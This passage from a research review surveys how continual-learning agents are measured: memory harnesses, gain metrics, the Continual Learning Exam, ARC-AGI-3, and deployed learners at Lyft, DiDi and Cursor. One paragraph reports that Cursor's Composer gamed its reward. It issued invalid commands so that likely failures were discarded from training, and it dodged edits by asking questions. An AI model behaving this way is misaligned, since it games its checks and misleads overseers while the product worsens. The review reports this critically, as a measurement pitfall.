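Plain context with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on both measures but still left three quarters of its headroom unused. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. The evidence against ACE and Notepad is fairly strong, but Mem0 matched plain context on gain when both used GPT-5.4, and its lower reward is within the margin of error. The sequences are also short. A test with thousands of problems might rank the harnesses differently, because plain context gets more expensive as the history grows, and eventually the history no longer fits in the context window. Stronger models have also come out since.

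Asawa and colleagues split gain into stability and plasticity. Stability is the gain on the first problem after the environment changes, when the agent has only older experience to draw on. Plasticity is the gain on the problems that follow, when it can adapt to the new conditions. Notepad with Sonnet had the largest stability gain but adapted less well. Plain context and Claude Code adapted fastest, while ACE, and plain context with GPT-5.4, had almost no stability gain. Stability is measured on very few problems, however. The poker sequence changes opponent four times in 120 hands, so each run has only four hands for measuring stability, and luck with the cards affects each of them.

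The transcript of one furniture run shows the agent giving its latest feedback far more weight than its longer record of sales. After a score of 0.945, the agent decided that it had forecast too many sales of a king-size bed in New York, and it flattened the next forecast to about 228 beds a year. The next score was 0.936, and the agent then forecast growth from 321 beds to 580 over five years. Each score was a single number covering 75 forecasts, so neither could show that the bed forecast was wrong.

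By the fifteenth study in the survival sequence, an agent had seen earlier studies that measured family history, education and a protein level, which the current study did not measure. It failed to use those earlier studies. It decided that patient groups defined by these variables belonged to some other study and gave 28 of the 36 groups identical survival rates. It scored 0.005, while the best achievable score is about 0.16.

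### How far to trust a gain

Gain depends heavily on the memoryless run, but Asawa and colleagues did that run only once for each harness on each sequence, and their margins of error for gain include only the variation between runs with memory. The poker results in the table show how much this matters. They are total winnings over the same 120 hands, in big blinds (a standard betting unit), for five harnesses that all use GPT-5.4.

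| Harness | Winnings with memory | Winnings without memory | Gain over its own memoryless run | Gain over plain GPT-5.4 without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | 95.8 | 133.6 | −37.8 | −37.8 |
| ACE | 143.5 | 141.9 | +1.6 | +9.9 |
| Mem0 | 73.4 | 90.4 | −17.0 | −60.2 |
| Notepad | 81.3 | 81.1 | +0.2 | −52.3 |
| Codex (one run) | 85.0 | 64.5 | +20.5 | −48.6 |

The third column ranges from 64.5 to 141.9, although every harness uses the same model and cards, and none has any memory. The harnesses' different instructions to the model probably explain part of this range, and luck the rest. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has the largest gain over its own memoryless run because that run went badly. Measured against plain GPT-5.4, Codex loses nearly 50 big blinds.

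*Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (Huang and Ma, 2026) uses the last column's method and gives every harness the same memoryless baseline for each model and sequence. Against that baseline, Mem0's poker result is a loss of 0.50 big blinds per hand, compared with a loss of 0.14 when the same play is measured against its own baseline. Comparing a harness with its own memoryless run shows whether its history helps it, while comparing it with the shared run shows whether someone with a bare model would benefit from adding the harness. If a harness's instructions make the model play worse and its notes then repair the damage, it would do well in the first comparison and show no gain in the second.

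A system can also show a large gain because it scores badly without memory. In the survival sequence, a score of 0 means the agent did no better than giving every group the study's average survival rate. Notepad with Sonnet totalled −0.78 over the 20 studies, the worst result of the 12 systems, but it had the largest gain because its memoryless run totalled −1.58. Plain context with the same model rose from 0.58 to 0.76, a much better result with about a quarter of the gain. Dividing by headroom narrows the difference but doesn't reverse it, since the normalised gains are about 16 and 7 per cent. When a strong start leaves little headroom, dividing by it also makes small changes look very large, as happens with forward transfer in COOM, which has the same kind of formula. Gain should therefore be reported together with reward.

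The length of the sequence also affects the measured gain. Suppose an agent without memory uses 10 of its 15 queries on every database question and earns 0.33. With memory, it does the same for the first ten questions, then needs only three queries per question and earns 0.80. Its normalised gain is 35 per cent over 20 questions and 52.5 per cent over 40, although it learned the same things at the same moment. The order of the problems has a similar effect, because an agent that meets the most informative questions early has more questions left on which to use what it learned. Asawa and colleagues shuffle the order within each stage where the design allows it and average over the runs. This removes much of the luck, but the result still applies only to the designers' chosen order of stages.

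### Notes that make later work worse

Past experience can do harm, as the negative gain in the poker table shows. Huang and Ma looked for the cause in individual notes. They ran four memory systems on three of the sequences with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, froze the stored notes partway through, and broke them into single claims. They then tested one claim at a time by replaying later problems with and without it, five times each. They counted a claim as harmful if the whole 95 per cent interval for its effect lay below zero.

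Between 12 and 33 per cent of the claims were harmful, depending on the system and the sequence. Chance alone would produce about 2.5 per cent. Some claims had gone out of date, some didn't fit the later problems, and some relied on information the agent no longer had when it used them.

Huang and Ma's own system, RIKA, adds a claim to its notes immediately only if the environment directly confirmed it, as when the agent inspects a table and sees where the prices are. It adds a generalisation only once the pieces of evidence for it outnumber those against it by at least three. When Huang and Ma let the system add every claim immediately, its score on the database sequence fell from 0.281 to 0.225.

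RIKA had a higher average score than plain context with all four models tested. With GPT-5.4, for example, it scored 0.232 against 0.183. Plain context's lead over the earlier memory systems therefore seems to come from how those systems chose their notes. But RIKA came first in only 14 of the 24 combinations of model and sequence, and its designers developed it with this benchmark in mind.

An agent's choice of what to keep also matters in Continual-ARC, a stream of small grid puzzles that return later with new inputs, so that an agent can reuse a stored method but not a stored answer. Each wrong submission and each demonstration uses up part of a budget, and good notes should reduce how much the agent uses on the second visit. A blog post, *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), describes the results for three harnesses. In one of them, the stored notes reached the model on nearly all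 of the 175 return visits but saved none of the budget, because they contained general advice. When the experimenters told the agents to keep one runnable program per puzzle, the agents saved between 17 and 62 per cent of the budget that learning could have saved.

### The Continual Learning Exam

*Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, October 2026) tests agents on longer pieces of professional work. It has 120 tasks with five levels each. In one task, the agent looks after the design of a computer chip. It compares the design with a newer version, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fix, prepares a security review, and writes a notice for customers about chips already sold. To pass a level and reach the next, an agent must satisfy every item on a checklist, which averages 19 items at the first level and 37 at the fifth.

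Zhao and colleagues ran 17 combinations of harness and model through the tasks in one fixed order. The model weights stayed frozen, but the harness could carry notes from task to task. Each combination went through all the tasks twice. In one run, it could submit only once per level. In the other, an agent that failed a level was told which checklist category it had failed and could revise its work and submit once more.

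The best combination, Claude Code with Opus 5, cleared 42.2 per cent of the 600 levels with one submission and 47.7 per cent with two. It finished all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks. Feedback and revision raised scores by a median of 5.3 percentage points. The largest rise was for Claude Code with Sonnet 5, from 27.0 to 40.2 per cent.

Correcting individual answers could produce a rise of this size without any learning across tasks. Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent chance of passing each level it reaches, and a failure ends the task. It then clears 19.4 per cent of all levels on average. If a second submission corrects one in seven of its failures, its chance per level rises to 57 per cent and it clears 25 per cent of the levels, a rise of more than five points, even if it remembers nothing from one level to the next.

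The same compounding affects the later levels, because an agent must pass each level to reach the next. An agent whose chance of passing each level rose from 65 to 74 per cent would gain 9 points at the first level and 12 at the fourth with no lessons at all. Sonnet 5 gained 9 points at the first level and 17 at the fourth. Compounding may therefore explain most of this pattern, though lessons building up could also have contributed.

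Agents were also more likely to pass a level the further up they had got. With one submission, the median pass rate was 50 per cent at the second level and 75 per cent at the fifth, counting only the tasks in which an agent had reached that level. Zhao and colleagues warn that the tasks that reach later levels are the ones each agent finds easiest. If an agent had a 90 per cent chance of passing every level in half the tasks and a 30 per cent chance in the other half, its pass rate would rise from 60 to 75 to 84 per cent over the first three levels, because the hard tasks drop out.

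Some of the differences between the two runs must come from noise or bad notes, since DeepSeek V4 Pro in the OpenClaw harness did worse with the second chance, clearing 10.0 per cent of levels instead of 11.3. Grading also adds some uncertainty, because one wrongly failed checklist item fails the whole level. The grader, a language model, matched human judgments on 96.9 per cent of items. Levels average 27 items, so if disagreements fell at random, more than half of all levels would contain at least one.

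Learning across tasks may still have happened, but the Exam's two runs can't isolate it because the harness kept its notes in both. Zhao and colleagues say that isolating it would take a matched run that resets the harness before each task, which is the memoryless run needed to measure gain.

### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize foundation launched in March 2026, compares agents with people instead of with a memoryless run. The agent sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the official score compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with the number taken by people who are also new to the game. A score of 100 per cent means that the agent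 completed every level at least as efficiently as the human reference. The score is in effect a time to threshold, counted in environment steps, so an agent that wins only after long blind trial and error scores lower.

The best verified score on the semi-private games rose from 0.51 per cent in March to 7.78 per cent in July, with GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. When the harness also preserved the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, it reached 99.9 per cent and used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent with this kind of harness by December.

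The two September results, 62.7 and 98.6 per cent, came from the same weights at the same maximum reasoning effort, so the difference comes from what the agent could remember of its own play. OpenAI had already seen a similar effect with GPT-5.6. In one game described in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), no leading model got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. Published scores from before these changes therefore understate what the models could learn.

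A harness can also help by organising the learning. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and plan with it. This raised the score on the public games to 99 per cent with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. They used the stronger model to replay any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which accounts for part of that score. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model on a single GPU. Frieder's agents record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, and none trains its weights on the test games. One submission switched after six hours to a second set of weights, which Frieder had trained with reinforcement learning.

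The best agents score 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, so it can no longer separate them. It also measures learning only within a game. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, the model's notes last for one game, so an agent could get a perfect score without learning anything in one game that helps it in the next.

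## Observation of deployed systems that keep learning

Few reinforcement learning agents keep learning after they are deployed in the real world. Behdin and colleagues list agents that were frozen before use, including TD-Gammon, AlphaGo, OpenAI Five (which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2), GT Sophy (which beat professional players of a racing game), and controllers for stratospheric balloons and experimental fusion reactors. Exceptions include the systems that match drivers with riders at Lyft and DiDi, and the code-completion tool Cursor Tab. Most of the evidence that these systems improve comes from the companies that run them.

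### Lyft's driver matching

In 2021 Lyft adopted a matching algorithm that learns while it works. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, explain that it estimates the value of being a free driver at a given place and time, which is what an average driver there will earn over the next few hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, the value is $225. Leaving out cancellations and discounting, a trip is worth

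trip's worth = fare + value at the destination − value at the current place

A $45 fare to a place with a value of $200 is worth $20, and a $30 fare to a place with a value of $220 is worth $25, so the algorithm ranks the $30 trip higher. Every few seconds it gathers the waiting riders and free drivers and picks the set of matches with the highest total worth.

After each round of matching, the algorithm moves the value of the driver's starting place by a fraction of the trip's worth. With a learning rate of 0.1, the $20 trip raises Oakland's value from $225 to $227. The value falls where drivers sit idle. On New Year's Eve in Miami, when drivers were scarce, the estimates rose above those of the week before, and the two converged again at the end of the week. The algorithm was clearly tracking the change, but these curves don't show how much the tracking improved the matches.

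**The switchback test.** Companies usually test a change with an A/B test, which gives the new version to randomly chosen users and the old version to the rest. An A/B test would have misled Lyft because both groups share the same drivers. If the new algorithm brought more drivers to the airport, riders given the old version would benefit too, and the measured difference would be wrong.

Azagirre and colleagues used a *switchback test*, which turns the new algorithm on and off for a whole region at once. In their simplified example, they divide the week into pairs of one-hour blocks. They choose the old or new algorithm at random for the first block of each pair, use the other one for the second block, and reverse every choice the following week. Each hour of the week, such as Monday at 8 am, is therefore tested once under each algorithm.

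The main difficulty is *carryover*, the effect of one block's algorithm on the next block. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) works out the best design for different assumptions about how long carryover lasts. At Lyft, most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch, because the algorithm can move drivers across a city only by giving them trips in that direction. The blocks therefore had to be longer than four hours, and the researchers discarded the data from just before and after each switch. Longer blocks give fewer comparisons per week, so the test ran for a month.

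Requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13 per cent, rider cancellations fell by 3 per cent and five-star ratings rose by 1 per cent. Lyft used internal models to estimate, from the additional rides, a revenue gain of more than $30 million a year.

All these figures compare the new algorithm with Lyft's older one, which was short-sighted about where a trip would leave the driver. The new algorithm both looked ahead and kept learning. Behdin and colleagues present the gains as a benefit of continual learning, but an algorithm using a fixed table of driver values learned from past trips would also have looked ahead.

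In *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022), DiDi used a simulator to compare two online learners with a network that had learned driver values from past data and received no updates. The table shows each one's gain in driver income over short-sighted matching, averaged over three days of real requests.

| Method | City I | City II | City III |
|---|---|---|---|
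| Fixed values from past data | 2.9% | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| Earlier online learner | 4.0% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Newer online learner | 4.3% | 1.4% | 4.2% |

In Cities I and III, the fixed values achieved about 70 per cent of the newer learner's gain, so most of the benefit there came from looking ahead. The online learners differ from the fixed method in other ways, so learning may not explain all of the remaining gap. With only three days of data, the ranking of the methods in City II could be due to chance.

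DiDi then tested the newer learner live against short-sighted matching for two weeks in five cities, alternating between the two every three hours. Driver income rose by 1.3 per cent on average but fell by 0.7 per cent in one small city. If DiDi's markets settle as slowly as Lyft's, the effects of each method carried over into most of the next three-hour block and may have hidden part of the gain.

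### Cursor Tab and Composer

Cursor is a program for writing code. Its Tab feature predicts the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company trains the model on users' responses. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

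0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it is worth showing only if p is above 25 per cent.

Cursor trains its Tab model with a policy-gradient method, which needs data from the current version of the model. The company therefore releases a version, collects users' responses and trains the next version on them. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 updates a day. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so each update can draw on 25 million or more.

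The new model makes 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate is 28 per cent higher. Users therefore accept about as many suggestions as before, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, and the benefit is fewer interruptions. If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 25, the new model would make 79 on the same requests, and users would again accept about 25 but reject 54 instead of 75.

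Jackson and colleagues compare the new model only with "the previous model" and don't describe the test or give a margin of error. Their figures also don't separate the effect of frequent updates from that of any other differences between the two models.

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report updating the model as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 per cent, and follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13 per cent.

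Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Training originally discarded any example with an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Its editing rate fell sharply until Cursor's engineers noticed and changed the reward. During such a period, the reward could rise while the product got worse, so a learning curve that showed only reward would be misleading.

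### What live tests can show

Live tests measure performance with real drivers, riders and programmers, whose behaviour is hard to simulate. Lyft's switchback test is good evidence that in 2021 the new algorithm served its cities better than the old one.

But a single average difference between two systems doesn't show how that difference changes over time. Suppose one new system is 10 per cent better than the old one from the first day and never improves, while another starts level with the old one and climbs steadily to 20 per cent better over a month. Both average 10 per cent better over the month, but plotting the difference week by week would distinguish them.

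Comparing the same system before and after a period of learning is less reliable, because other things change too. If programmers who dislike Tab's suggestions turn the feature off, the acceptance rate rises even if the model stays the same.

Published cases are also a selective sample, because companies have little reason to describe failures and usually report the version that worked. For example, an early version of Lyft's algorithm recommended poor matches in a significant number of cases, and the published gains come from a later version.

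Researchers who run health trials have developed a check on whether a rising trend reflects learning or chance. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analyses data from Oralytics, a phone app that learns when to send people prompts about brushing their teeth. The app made two decisions a day for each of 72 participants over 70 days, or about 10,000 decisions in total, which is a tenth of the Atari 100k budget.

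For people who had been brushing poorly and hadn't opened the app the day before, the estimated benefit of a morning prompt rose during the trial, which looked like learning. Trella and colleagues then simulated the trial 500 times with the true benefit in that situation set to zero. The simulated estimates followed a very similar path, so the trend was probably due to chance. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) had introduced this method for a trial of exercise prompts.

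In two other situations, the real estimates moved well away from the simulated ones. The algorithm had learned that prompts helped some poor brushers in the evening and did not help some people who already brushed well in the morning. This check can show that an algorithm learned something, but not how much the learning improved people's brushing.

### A frozen copy as the control

A company can measure how much continued learning helps by freezing a copy of the agent on launch day and giving it a small share of the traffic, such as 5 per cent of users, while the learning agent serves everyone else. Both copies start with the same policy and face the same holidays and price changes, so any lasting difference in their performance comes from what the agent has learned since launch. The frozen copy serves the same purpose as the memoryless run in tests of language-model agents.

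Suppose the learning and frozen copies of a code-completion agent both start with an acceptance rate of 30 per cent. Three months later, the learning copy is still at 30 per cent and the frozen copy has fallen to 25. A before-and-after comparison of the learning copy would show no improvement, but comparing it with the frozen copy shows that learning added 5 percentage points. If both had risen to 35 per cent, the users or their work must have changed, and learning would have added nothing.

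This control may give users of the frozen copy a worse service, and its results are noisy when their share is small. If the 5 per cent share amounts to 500 suggestions a day, an acceptance rate near 30 per cent has a daily standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a 1-point gap would take weeks to establish.

Splitting users between the two copies also fails where users affect one another, as at Lyft. The company would have to alternate between the copies over time or assign whole cities to each. If it alternated, the learning agent would have to either stop learning while the frozen copy runs or learn from matches the frozen copy made.

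A frozen copy of a model becomes outdated, so almost any updating will eventually look good beside it. *A Unified Batch Online Learning Framework for Click Prediction* (2018) therefore recommends comparing an online learner with both its original version and a regularly retrained model. It also recommends keeping snapshots so that engineers can return to an earlier version if the model goes wrong.

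The closest published example comes from click prediction, which is not reinforcement learning because the model only predicts what users will do. *Monolith* (2022) describes a recommendation system from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In a live A/B test on advertisements, one model kept training on new clicks and the other trained in batches. On each of seven days, the continuously trained model scored 14 to 18 per cent higher at ranking clicked items above unclicked ones. The gap was 14.4 per cent on the first day and 15.2 per cent on the last, so fresh data seems to have helped immediately, without the benefit building up over the week.

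### Should deployed agents keep learning?

Behdin and colleagues argue that many deployed agents should keep learning. They call a deployment *measurable* if the agent can't find the best policy with its limited capacity and resources but still receives a reward it can learn from. In such a deployment, no policy within the agent's reach is best in every situation. The agent can use the reward to find where its current policy falls short, so ignoring the reward lowers its performance. They expect a frozen agent to decline repeatedly until people notice and retrain it, while a continual learner keeps its performance up. In their small simulated example, a fixed policy for swinging a pendulum fails as the joint rusts, while a continual learner adapts.

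The argument depends on continued learning going well. PPO's performance on the simulated ant kept falling as the friction changed, even though it never stopped learning. A frozen copy could have done better than an agent like that, so a company can't assume its own agent will benefit from continued learning.

The argument also depends on a trustworthy reward. Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to cases where a reliable signal exists. They give the example of a Roomba, which gets thorough scoring from instruments in a factory but only sporadic feedback in a home. Composer's broken commands show that even plentiful feedback may be unreliable.

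Engineers can test a fixed policy for as long as they like before releasing it, but an agent that keeps learning may later behave differently from the version they tested. Azagirre and colleagues say such algorithms are still rare in critical operations because people find them hard to trust.

Safeguards can reduce the risk. Cursor tests each new version of Composer before release. Oralytics sent each phone a schedule of prompts for the full 70 days, so the app could keep using the last schedule when the learning service failed. Two such failures affected 23 and 24 participants.

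Behdin and colleagues reply that fixed policies are risky too, because they degrade as the world changes. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy. Both would also help a company that retrains its agent only occasionally.

**Periodic retraining.** Uber also matches drivers and riders using estimates of driver value, but it retrains its model weekly on past trips. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* cites the need for stability as one reason online learning is difficult there. The system runs in more than 400 cities. In switchback tests, it raised driver earnings by 0.52 per cent and cut rider cancellations by 2.2 per cent, compared with 3 per cent at Lyft. The two companies started from different systems, so these figures can't show which approach is better, but weekly retraining clearly captured some of the benefit. When the model's predictions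 get worse, the matching system automatically relies on them less.

LinkedIn compared updating a model that predicts clicks on job advertisements with retraining it from scratch. *Incremental Learning for Personalized Recommender Systems* (2021) reports no significant difference in revenue, though updating cut training time by 71 per cent.

Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a legitimate way to keep learning. They object that people usually decide when it happens, and that an agent might choose better moments itself. This narrows the disagreement to how often an agent should update and who decides.

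The best retraining frequency depends on how quickly the world changes. Weekly retraining can capture a regular Monday rush hour but will respond too late to an unexpected shortage of drivers. In an offline experiment on two days of advertising clicks, *Monolith* compared a model that received no updates with models updated at different intervals. The model without updates had a ranking score of about 79.4 out of 100. Updating every five hours raised the score to 79.66, every hour to 79.78, and every 30 minutes to 79.80.
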